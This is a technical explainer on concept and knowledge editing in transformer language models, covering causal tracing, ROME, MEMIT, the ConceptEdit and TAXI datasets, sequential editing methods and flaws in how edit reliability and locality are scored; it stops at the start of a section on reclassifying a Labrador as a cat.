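# Concept editing in transformers: locating and changing a single concept

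## Concepts, facts and how a single fact is edited

Concept editing is a group of techniques for changing how a trained language model handles one concept, such as "publisher", "cat" or "anger", without retraining it. It grew out of knowledge editing, which does the same for a single fact. For example, an engineer takes a model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" and alters some of its internal numbers so that it answers "baseball", while trying to leave everything else unchanged. Editing is appealing because facts go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive. Concepts are broader and vaguer than facts, and researchers repeatedly ask whether tools made for facts work on concepts, why models spread a concept over several tokens and layers, and whether anyone can change one concept without harming related ones.

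### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this research uses transformers, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, two older open models that editing researchers have used heavily. Every layer reads the running vector at each token position and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as

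$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the layer's attention part has added its share. Because layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have contributed up to that point. An editor can therefore change one layer's contribution, or divide a change among several.

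The attention part carries information between positions. By the time a model has processed "The Space Needle", attention has brought "Space" to the position of "Needle". The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position by itself: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers often describe this as a store of associations. The vector that enters the second matrix is a key, and the vector that comes out is the value filed under that key. (Attention has keys and values of its own, which are unrelated.)

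Neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, often stand for more than one thing, which makes them less convenient for editing. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Many researchers work with features instead. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal vectors, usually a direction. Its strength predicts that a concept is present, and manipulating it changes how the model expresses that concept. Finding one such direction does not prove that the model represents the concept only there.

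Two tools for working with features come up again and again, and Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, give compact formulas for both. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network that rewrites a vector $h$ from the residual stream as a sum of a few features:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad h_{\mathrm{rec}} = W_2 c + b_2$$

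The vector $c$ has many more entries than $h$, but training the SAE pushes most of them to zero while keeping the reconstruction $h_{\mathrm{rec}}$ close to $h$. Each column of $W_2$ is one feature, and the matching entry of $c$ gives its current strength. To strengthen a feature, a researcher raises its entry in $c$ and feeds the new reconstruction back into the model.

A steering vector needs no extra network. For example, a researcher can run the model on sentences that express anger and on sentences that do not, then average the difference between the two sets of residual streams. Adding a multiple of that average to the stream while the model writes makes its text angrier, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Neither tool requires changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

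### What researchers mean by a concept

Barez and colleagues give the broadest definition in current use. They define a concept as a distinct unit of information that can be recognised as the same across different contexts. The concept "financial institution", for example, should stay roughly the same wherever it occurs, whereas the word "bank" may mean a lender or a riverside. A concept does not need to have a human name under this definition. Papers on editing need a narrower definition, because an editor has to say what to change and how to tell whether it changed.

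*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a pair $C = (c, d)$, a name and a definition. For example, the name might be "publisher" and the definition roughly "a company that prints and distributes books or electronic media". Concrete things such as Victoria University Press are instances of the concept, linked to it by the relation "is a". *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) puts more emphasis on inheritance, defining a concept as a category whose members inherit its properties. Dogs bark and wag their tails, so a pitbull, which is a dog, does too.

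*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a set of words, examples or features in which people can see something in common, provided that researchers can locate it inside the model. Its examples include Harry Potter, Sunday and guns, which are not all categories in the way that "dog" is; Harry Potter is closer to a topic. Because the definition requires localization, an idea with no identifiable place or direction in the model does not count as a concept, whereas under the other two definitions it would be a concept that is hard to edit.

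The definitions go with different operations. Wang and colleagues redefine a concept by keeping its name $c$ and replacing its definition $d$ with another, $d^*$, taken from an unrelated or a neighbouring concept. Powell and colleagues leave the categories unchanged and move one member between them. For example, they reclassify the pitbull as a cat, after which the model should no longer say that it barks. A third operation, which Han and colleagues apply to emotions, strengthens or weakens a concept in what the model writes without teaching the model anything false or new. Gur-Arieh and colleagues aim for erasure, the most drastic operation. After erasure, the model should be unable to produce correct information about the concept, such as guns in a chatbot for children, but should keep its other knowledge and abilities.

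All four inherit methods or yardsticks from the editing of facts, where the machinery is explicit enough to follow by hand.

### Causal tracing

Before changing a fact, it helps to know which internal states matter when the model recalls it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (the Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Their procedure, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt.

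1. In the clean run the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal state along the way.
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The model no longer has a usable subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run they keep the noise but put one saved state, from one layer at one token position, back in place. Everything after that state then runs as usual.

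If the third run brings "Seattle" back, the restored state carries much of the information needed to produce that answer. The paper measures this with the indirect effect, which is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the third run for each layer and position maps the indirect effect across the model.

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already predicted correctly, noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. As expected, some of the strongest recoveries came at the end of the prompt, right before the answer. But there was also an early site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Most of this came from MLP outputs, whose effect there peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for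 attention. Meng and colleagues got these two figures by restoring about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect. The last subject token is not always the decisive one. In "Mitsubishi Electric", for example, the decisive position was "Mitsubishi".

Based on these maps, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties of that subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. Other researchers have since disputed how much causal tracing reveals about the best place to edit, but the hypothesis led directly to an editing method.

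### How ROME rewrites one fact

ROME (rank-one model editing) treats the second matrix, $W$, of one middle MLP layer as a memory, where multiplying a key by $W$ returns a value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that leads the model to output "Paris".

The key, $k_*$, is the vector the model produces at the last token of "The Space Needle", just before the matrix $W$. That vector varies with the preceding text, so Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short random openings. They use gradient descent to find the value, $v_*$, a vector that makes "Paris" the likely answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", to preserve the subject's basic identity while its location changes. This is sensible for a fact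 about a building, but it works against an edit that turns a pitbull into a cat, because that edit has to change how the model continues "a pitbull is a".

With both vectors in hand, the new matrix follows from a formula:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $W'$ is the edited matrix. $Wk_*$ is the value the layer returned for the subject before the edit, so $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the wanted value and the old one. The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use, records which entries of the keys tend to be large together. Nobody has the full list of keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ by running Wikipedia text through the model. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, and $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that $W'k_*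 = v_*$ exactly.

The formula solves a least-squares problem in which the new matrix must return the new value for the new key while keeping its total squared error on the old associations as small as possible. Suppose $V$ holds the old values and $W$ was already the best fit, so that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. Imposing the condition with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ gives $W'KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and the condition $W'k_* = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$. The derivation assumes, for the sake of the algebra, that training had already made $W$ a best fit.

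A case small enough for pencil and paper shows what the update does to other keys. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, so that the memory returns every key unchanged. Let the subject's key be $k_* = (1, 0)$ and the wanted value $v_* = (0, 1)$. The gap is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$, the denominator is 1, and the edited matrix comes out as

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

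The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$, which is at right angles to the subject's key, still returns $(0,1)$. But the edit also unintentionally changes the output for a related key, $(0.8, 0.6)$, which points mostly the same way as $k_*$. This key returned itself before the edit and now returns $(0, 1.4)$.

### How far other keys move

The general rule is short. When ROME edits the key $k_*$, the output for any other key $k$ moves by the gap $v_* - Wk_*$ times the fraction

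$$p = \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for $k_*$ itself. In the small example, it is 0 for the key at right angles and 0.8 for the related key, whose output therefore moves by $0.8 \times (-1, 1)$. The edit thus also changes the outputs for keys similar to $k_*$.

The similarity between two keys is measured here by their inner product weighted by $C^{-1}$. Suppose the two entries of a key tend to rise and fall together, so that $C$ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The related key $(0.8, 0.6)$ then moves by half the gap instead of four fifths. The key $(0, 1)$, which did not move before, now moves by half the gap in the opposite direction. The ordinary angle between two keys is therefore a poor guide to whether editing one will disturb the other.

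Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived this fraction and measured it for pairs among 128 subjects, in eleven models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 13B. In every layer of every model, some of the fractions were not zero. They would all be zero if each subject had a direction to itself, and edits would then do no collateral damage. Most of the measured fractions were close to zero, but a long tail of pairs overlapped strongly, and larger models within a family tended to have less overlap. The researchers also extended the formula to a series of edits, in which the unwanted shifts add up.

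Their most striking pair is Vladimir Mayakovsky, the poet, and Vladimir Bukovsky, the Soviet dissident. In the first layer of three GPT-2 models and GPT-J, the fraction between them was above 0.95, so an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French also changed Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues read this as a sign that the model ties related knowledge together. Shared spelling may partly explain the overlap. Both names start with "Vladimir" and end in "ovsky", and another of their pairs, Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, also ends in the same characters. At the first layer, a model has done little processing beyond the tokens themselves, and ROME normally edits much later, around layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. The same arithmetic applies at any layer, but researchers need to measure each time which keys overlap and whether a person would call them related.

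### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME puts the whole of one fact into one layer. Its successor, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, is MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together and spreads them out. In each layer it solves for a change $\Delta$ to the second MLP matrix:

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the new facts, and $R$ holds the gap between the desired and current values for each fact. $C_0$ corresponds to $C$ in ROME, multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old associations count. MEMIT fits the new facts and the old associations together in one least-squares problem, so the result is a compromise between them, and the new facts are no longer strict conditions. With the same numbers as in the small example and $C_0$ equal to the identity matrix, a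 single MEMIT step closes only half the gap, so the key $(1,0)$ returns $(0.5, 0.5)$.

MEMIT spreads each edit across several layers through the residual stream. In GPT-J, it edits the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, the range identified by causal tracing. For each fact, it first finds the vector that the stream should hold at the subject's last token after layer 8. It then edits the layers in order. At layer 3 it aims to add a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, at layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8, where it aims to add the rest. It recomputes the keys after editing each layer, because each edit changes the input to every later layer.

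With the change spread across six layers, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts used for editing after 10,000 edits, against 21.0% when Meng and colleagues applied ROME to the same facts one after another. Spreading the change does not remove the overlap between keys, because a neighbouring subject may share a direction with the edited one in any of the six layers.

### Reliability, generalization and locality

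Three scores recur in almost every editing paper. Reliability, which some papers call efficacy, is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the very prompt used for the edit. Generalization is how often it gives the new answer to rephrased prompts, such as "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?" Locality, or specificity, is how far everything outside the edit stays the same: Kobe Bryant should still play basketball. Wang and colleagues write all three as averages of yes-or-no outcomes. For locality the formula is

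$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in O}\;\mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_{\theta}(x)\}$$

where $O$ is a set of prompts outside the scope of the edit, $f_\theta$ is the model before it and $f_{\theta_e}$ the model after. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average.

High reliability alone doesn't show that an edit succeeded. In the ROME experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J reached 100% reliability, but the fine-tuned model got nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. Whether an edit generalizes also depends on how generalization is defined. Some researchers only test paraphrases, but *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes every question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact. A model that labels a pitbull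 a cat but still describes it as barking passes the paraphrase test and fails the broader one.

Locality is the hardest of the three to measure well, partly because of the fraction $p$. A random unrelated prompt will usually have a key that barely overlaps with the edited one, so it will look safe whatever the editing method. Meng and colleagues therefore chose closely related test prompts for CounterFact, their set of 21,919 deliberately false facts. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower, they would ask about other places in Paris, such as the Louvre, because they considered nearby subjects most exposed to spillover. Wang and colleagues drew their locality prompts at random from the remaining, unaffiliated concepts, which is a less demanding test.

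The scoring can also go wrong. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an unedited Llama-3-8B model 2,000 locality questions from zsRE, a widely used set. The model's answers agreed with the official ones for only about 33% of the questions, and just 0.5% of those agreeing answers matched the official wording exactly. Where the answers disagreed, a laxer score that checks one token at a time still gave the model 37.6%, since a model given "Massachusetts" tends to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues recommend dropping official answers and comparing the model's full distribution of predicted probabilities before and after the edit. The formula from Wang and colleagues already compares the model's answers before and after the edit, which deals with part of the complaint, but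 it only counts whether they match, so it misses small changes in the probabilities.

### Why a concept is more than a pile of facts

Editing a concept by changing every fact about it requires a complete list of those facts, which nobody has. The length of the list is a smaller problem, since MEMIT can write 10,000 facts at once. For uranium, Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain, someone would have to find and edit every relation involving uranium that the model encodes. They found fact-by-fact editing less effective than removing the concept's features.

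Overlap between keys can also help or harm a concept edit. In a fact edit, any change to another subject is damage. An edit to "dog", however, should also change the Labrador and the Pekingese while leaving the wolf as it was. ROME's formula doesn't distinguish members of the concept from other subjects, and it uses the same fraction to determine how much each one changes.

Han and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT are insufficient in principle for editing a concept. These methods update discrete units of knowledge, whereas a concept goes beyond knowledge and is a synthesis that "cannot be exhaustively enumerated using discrete knowledge units". They take this as a starting point and do not prove it. A sceptic could reply that, for a concept like uranium, a long enough list of facts might be sufficient in practice. The argument is much stronger for their own example, emotion. A model that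 writes more angrily about an ordinary morning has not changed its answer to any question about what anger is, and there is no subject, relation and object to rewrite. They therefore treat concept editing as a separate branch of model editing, which aims to change the model's representation of a concept and leaves updating knowledge to other methods.

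## Replacing the definition of "publisher"

To test whether fact-editing methods work on concepts, Wang and colleagues built ConceptEdit, a dataset in which every edit gives one concept the definition of another. In one edit, the model should learn to complete "The definition of publisher is" with "very tall building", the definition of "skyscraper". An unedited model hardly ever produces these false definitions, so a model that does almost certainly learned them from the edit.

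### The ConceptEdit dataset

The concepts come from DBpedia, a public database that sorts people, places, organisations and other things into a tree of classes. Wang and colleagues started from 783 classes and kept 452 that had instances. DBpedia doesn't define its classes, so they took definitions from Wikidata, another public database, and replaced unclear ones by hand. The dataset also lists 8,767 instances, about 19 per concept, and groups the concepts under 22 superclasses, the top branches of the tree.

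Some of the instances are wrong. The list for "military person" includes the 27th Indiana Infantry Regiment and a civil war. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether each model classified the instances as members of the concept. If it classified none of them that way, they had the model generate one.

Each concept gets two replacement definitions, one from its own superclass and one from another. For "military person", these are the definitions of "jockey" (someone who rides horses in races) and "settlement" (a place where people live). Wang and colleagues expected same-superclass edits to be easier because the two concepts have something in common. For superclasses with fewer than five concepts, they drew the replacement from the whole dataset, so a few pairs labeled same-superclass may contain concepts from different superclasses.

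Wang and colleagues edited the open models GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, and compared four methods on each. Fine-tuning adjusts one MLP layer by gradient descent until the model gives the new definition. ROME and MEMIT work as they do for facts. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts a line such as "Definition of publisher: very tall building" before every question. They made one edit at a time and restored the original model before the next.

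### Two measures for concepts

They scored reliability, generalization and locality the same way as for edits to facts. The generalization test used twenty paraphrases, such as "When we refer to publisher, we are talking about". They added two measures designed for concepts.

Concept Consistency compares definitions by meaning. The edited model generates a definition, and GPT-4 scores it 1 if it is close to the new definition, −1 if close to the old one, and 0 if close to neither. A graduate student scored 50 of the same outputs and disagreed with GPT-4 on only three, and the two agreed on which outputs were close to the new definition.

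Instance Change measures whether the old members of the concept drop out. Before and after the edit, the researchers ask the model whether, for example, Victoria University Press belongs to the category "publisher". Averaged over $N$ questions, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(I_{\theta}(t_i \in C_i) - I_{\theta_e}(t_i \in C_i^*)\Big)$$

where $t_i$ is an instance, $C_i$ the concept with its old definition and $C_i^*$ the same concept with its new one. $I$ is 1 if the model answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no", $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta_e$ the edited one. An answer that goes from "yes" to "no" adds 1, the opposite change subtracts 1, and an unchanged answer adds nothing. Multiplied by 100, every published score corresponds to a whole number of concepts out of 452. This suggests that Wang and colleagues asked about one instance per concept, and that most of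 the 8,767 instances played no part in the score.

### New definitions, old members

For Llama-2-7B-Chat with same-superclass replacements, the measures gave quite different results. The last column counts concepts, and the others are percentages.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Instance Change | Definitions close to the new one (of 452) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 89.60 | 84.53 | 0.66 | 366 |
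| ROME | 92.46 | 70.92 | 92.75 | 32.74 | 202 |
| MEMIT | 91.18 | 78.47 | 89.89 | 30.75 | 264 |
| Prompting | 89.20 | 87.38 | 76.92 | 3.76 | 302 |

Before any edit, GPT-4 judged only 8 of the model's 452 definitions to be close to the replacement. After fine-tuning, 366 were close, but the answers about membership changed for a net of only three concepts (0.66%). The fine-tuned model could define a military person as someone who rides racehorses and still put a soldier in that category. ROME changed the membership answer for a net 148 concepts, about a third. But when the ROME-edited model wrote definitions freely, fewer than half were close to the replacement, and 184 were still closer to the original.

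The four methods rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. If the model worked out its membership answers from the new definition, the methods that teach the definition best should change the most answers. The published totals don't show whether ROME's 148 changed answers belong to the 202 concepts for which the model wrote the new definition. ROME may instead disturb the old answer more directly, without leading the model to apply the new definition. It installs its new value at the last token of the concept's name, so the value is also active when the model reads "publisher" in a question about Victoria University Press.

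Instance Change can't rule this out, because anything that makes the model answer "no" more often raises the score. A control would help, such as asking whether a soldier is still a military person after an edit to "publisher". The locality test only checks the definitions of unrelated concepts, such as bacteria.

Instance Change was lower on the other models. With same-superclass replacements, the best result for Mistral-7B was 16.81, with MEMIT, while fine-tuning scored 100 on reliability but 0 on Instance Change. On GPT-J, fine-tuning had the highest Instance Change of the four methods, 19.25, but its locality of 57.86 was the lowest for any model and method in the same-superclass half of the experiment, so some of the changed answers may result from damage to the model. Prompting GPT-J gave an Instance Change of −18.14 because the model had not identified some of the instances correctly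 before the edit, but did so once the false definition was placed before the question.

Taking the replacement from a different superclass made little difference to most scores. For example, ROME's Instance Change on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 34.51 instead of 32.74. But Concept Consistency dropped for every method. It fell from 366 to 341 definitions for fine-tuning and from 202 to 169 for ROME. In this harder half, ROME still scored 91.83 on reliability, although the model wrote the new definition for only 37% of the concepts.

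### How a perfect token score can go with a wrong definition

The gap between 91.83 and 37 comes largely from how researchers calculate reliability. They usually score the answer one token at a time, using teacher forcing. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once over the whole text. The model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones itself.

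Suppose the new definition is "very tall building" and each word is one token. A model that would have started its own answer with "company" gets the first token wrong. The evaluator still gives it "very" as the first word, and the model may then correctly predict "tall" and "building". If it does, its reliability is 67%, even though it would have described a company if it had generated the whole answer itself. Wang and colleagues print a case with this score in which the target and generated sentences have unrelated subjects. One is about a person who has travelled to space, and the other is about a group of plants.

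A perfect score is more puzzling because it means that each correct token is the model's top choice, given the correct tokens before it. A model that always writes its top choice would therefore reproduce the target exactly, since each correct token gives it the right context for the next. Wang and colleagues point to sampling, where the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The definitions in ConceptEdit average about 13 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the chance of drawing all 13 is $0.9^{13}$, or about 25%.

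Many departures from the target are harmless paraphrases, but some change the subject altogether. In one case with a reliability of 1.0, the target and the generated sentence both start with "the period", but one goes on to describe the time when the sun is visible and the other the time when organized baseball games are played. A few unlucky draws after the first two words are enough to get from one to the other. Conversely, an output that correctly described a curling player scored only 0.86 because its wording differed slightly.

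Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such shortcuts inflate the scores of fact edits, always having the model write its top choice. On Llama-3-8B, replacing teacher forcing with free generation, cut off at the length of the correct answer, left fine-tuning at 100% and lowered ROME only from 98.5% to 96.7%, which fits the argument above. Removing the cut-off had a much larger effect. When the model wrote until it stopped on its own, the share of answers that another language model judged correct fell from 95.4% to 47.8% for ROME and from 100% to 20.2% for fine-tuning. The edited models often gave the right answer and then continued with repetition or errors. One correctly began with "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

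With all shortcuts removed, six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with the roughly 96% usually reported in the literature. More recent work, such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), has started to take this into account by treating free generation as a core measure. Concept Consistency already relies on free generation, so it is better evidence than reliability that a model has learned a definition.

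### Should Victoria University Press stop being a publisher?

According to Wang and colleagues, an ideally edited model should no longer count Victoria University Press as a publisher. This makes sense if the edit changes what the word "publisher" means. Such a change would be a stipulative definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as giving a term a meaning without any commitment to how people used it before. Someone who agrees to use "publisher" for very tall buildings will call the Burj Khalifa a publisher and say that Victoria University Press isn't one. They will still know that Victoria University Press prints books, and they will have learned nothing new about books or buildings.

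But the same sentence can also be read as a false claim that the things everyone calls publishers are very tall buildings. On that reading, Victoria University Press is still a publisher and is also a very tall building, so "yes" is the right answer and the ideal Instance Change is zero. This reading sounds silly for skyscrapers, but less so for milder edits. If the new definition were "company owned by a state", many people would take it as news about publishers rather than a new use of the word.

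It is also possible that the model has learned to complete one sentence and nothing more. A few more questions would help to tell these cases apart:

| Question after the edit | The word has a new meaning | The model has a false belief about publishers | The model has learned one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Victoria University Press a publisher? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is Victoria University Press a very tall building? | No | Yes | No |
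| Is the Burj Khalifa a publisher? | Yes | Not necessarily | No |

Instance Change only covers the first row. A "yes" there could come from either a false belief or a memorised sentence, and a "no" may come from damage. The third row would be especially useful because an edit that redefines a concept should add new members as well as remove old ones, and a model that merely answers "no" more often would fail it.

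Part of the difficulty is that the edit doesn't specify how it should be interpreted. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that most editing methods receive only a prompt and a new answer, with no source, evidence or conversation to help interpret them. Even when the interpretation is clear, an edit may have several possible consequences. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, for example, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Redefinitions are even more ambiguous, since it isn't clear whether anything about the world has changed.

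Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether editing a concept should change its instances. In their results table, a higher Instance Change is better. In the abstract, they warn that editing methods may "distort the related instantial knowledge" and so lead to poor performance. In the conclusion, they say that existing methods have a very limited impact on instances, and call for stronger methods. ROME's 148 changed answers would count as a success by the table, as damage by the abstract and as too few by the conclusion. The table is easiest to defend if the edit is supposed to change what the word "publisher" means, while the abstract's warning fits better if Victoria University Press should have stayed a publisher.

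### Telling the model that the word has changed

A prompt can remove this ambiguity by stating that a word has a new meaning. Older models were often bad at following such instructions. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse, one task redefined a common word or symbol and then asked a simple question about it. In more than half of the model families, the largest model did no better than chance, because it tended to stick to the usual meaning.

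A newer model handles a similar task better. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. Suppose the model has to read "letter" as "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word (here, "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. The model switched words but still completed the sentence sensibly, as expected if only the vocabulary had changed.

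However, the model went back to preferring "mouse" if an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the test. When the instruction was to read "mouse" as "letter", the same sentence only weakened the instruction's effect. Other uses of a word nearby can therefore weaken or cancel its redefinition in a prompt.

This may help explain why prompting changed so few membership answers in ConceptEdit, even though the prompt contained the new definition. Wang and colleagues stated the definition but didn't tell the model to use it when answering. They also placed two solved examples between the definition and the question. In one, the question is whether FrancoAngeli, an Italian publishing house, belongs to the category "publisher", and the answer given is "yes". This example contradicts the edit when the edited concept is "publisher" itself. That flaw affects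 only one of the 452 concepts, so it can't account for the low scores overall. A more explicit instruction might have raised them, but Wang and colleagues didn't try one.

### Many redefinitions in the same model

An engineer who maintains a model would want to make many edits without resetting it each time. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used ROME to make up to 200 ConceptEdit edits in a row to Llama-2 7B, and tested all of them at the end. The model gave the new definition 49% of the time after 20 edits, but only 10% after 200. Locality fell from 36% to 5%, and Instance Change from 25 to −9. The model also lost abilities unrelated to the edits. Its score on a set of open-domain questions fell from 6.5% after 20 edits to zero after 200.

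The model retained more of the new answers and lost its general abilities more slowly after the same number of fact edits. Ma and colleagues conclude that conceptual knowledge is more abstract and harder to edit, which may be true, but the answers also differ in length. Most answers in zsRE, one of their two fact datasets, have fewer than 10 tokens, while the definitions in ConceptEdit average 13. Longer answers offer more chances for error, so a fairer comparison would use facts and definitions of equal length. Ma and colleagues also consider it unreasonable that old instances mostly stay in the redefined category, so they too assume the edit should remove them.

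They trace the collapse to the matrix that ROME keeps adding to. A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. Its condition number is the largest factor divided by the smallest:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

A high condition number means that a small further change can badly disturb the associations already stored. In a run of fact edits on the same model, the largest singular value of ROME's combined changes grew from 7 after 10 edits to 58 after 200. Ma and colleagues therefore compress any singular value of the combined changes that exceeds the largest one in the original matrix. After 200 concept edits, the model still gave 36% of the new definitions with compression, compared with 10% without it, and scored 22% instead of zero on the open-domain questions. Oddly, Instance Change with compression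 rose from 8 after 50 edits to 32 after 200, while the share of new definitions the model gave fell from 57% to 36%, so changes in membership and knowledge of the definition again moved in opposite directions.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, go further and stop adding to the matrix at all. Their method, MOSE, multiplies the original matrix $W_0$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which can rotate or reflect vectors but never changes their length. All the singular values stay the same, and so does the condition number. MOSE chooses $R$ to minimise

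$$\lambda\,\lVert RW_0K_0 - W_0K_0\rVert^2 + \lVert RW_0K_E - V_E\rVert^2$$

Here $K_0$ contains the keys whose values should stay the same, $K_E$ contains the keys of the edits, and $V_E$ contains their new values. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much weight the old knowledge gets.

A stable condition number doesn't by itself protect old knowledge. In the earlier two-dimensional example, ROME made the key $(1,0)$ return $(0,1)$ without affecting the key $(0,1)$. An orthogonal matrix can't do this, because if it sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, it has to send $(0,1)$ to either $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which gives an orthogonal matrix much more freedom, but the term with $\lambda$ is still needed to keep old values in place.

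Xu and colleagues made 4,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2 13B. ROME and MEMIT dropped to zero on reliability, generalization and locality for both facts and concepts. On Llama-3-8B, MOSE reached 98.9% reliability on the false facts of CounterFact, 97.0% on definitions from the same superclass and 78.6% on definitions from a different one. AlphaEdit, an earlier method that restricts changes to directions with little effect on existing knowledge, scored 90.2%, 81.5% and 70.1%. The superclass of the replacement thus had a large effect on reliability over a long series of edits, though it had hardly any when Wang and colleagues made single edits.

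These results are better evidence about the stability of the methods than about concepts. ConceptEdit has only 452 concepts, so unless Xu and colleagues added new ones, a series of 4,000 edits must change each concept about nine times on average. They also report only reliability, generalization and locality, which don't measure whether the redefined concepts lost any members.

The newest models in these ConceptEdit experiments are Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024. For Instance Change and Concept Consistency, the newest models with published results are Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, both from 2023. No one has tested whether a current model whose weights were edited to redefine "publisher" would apply the new definition to Victoria University Press.

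## Moving a pitbull into the category "cat"

Reclassifying a member is easier to score than redefining a concept because we can predict the results from the new category's properties. If a pitbull is now a cat, it should meow. TAXI measures whether a moved member takes on these new properties, whereas Instance Change only measured whether old members dropped out of a redefined concept.

### One edit, followed through

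TAXI contains 41 categories from six groups: animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments. Powell and colleagues chose four members for each category, 164 in all, and listed 183 properties. They moved each member into every other category in its group, so a dog can become a cat or a snake but not a trumpet. This gave them 976 edits and 11,120 multiple-choice questions, 9,168 about properties and the rest about the category itself.

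The pitbull is only the paper's illustration. The dogs in the dataset are the Labrador, Chihuahua, Pekingese and Bichon Frise. Suppose an edit turns the Labrador into a cat. The editing method receives the new category and nothing about its properties. TAXI's lists for the two animals divide up as follows:

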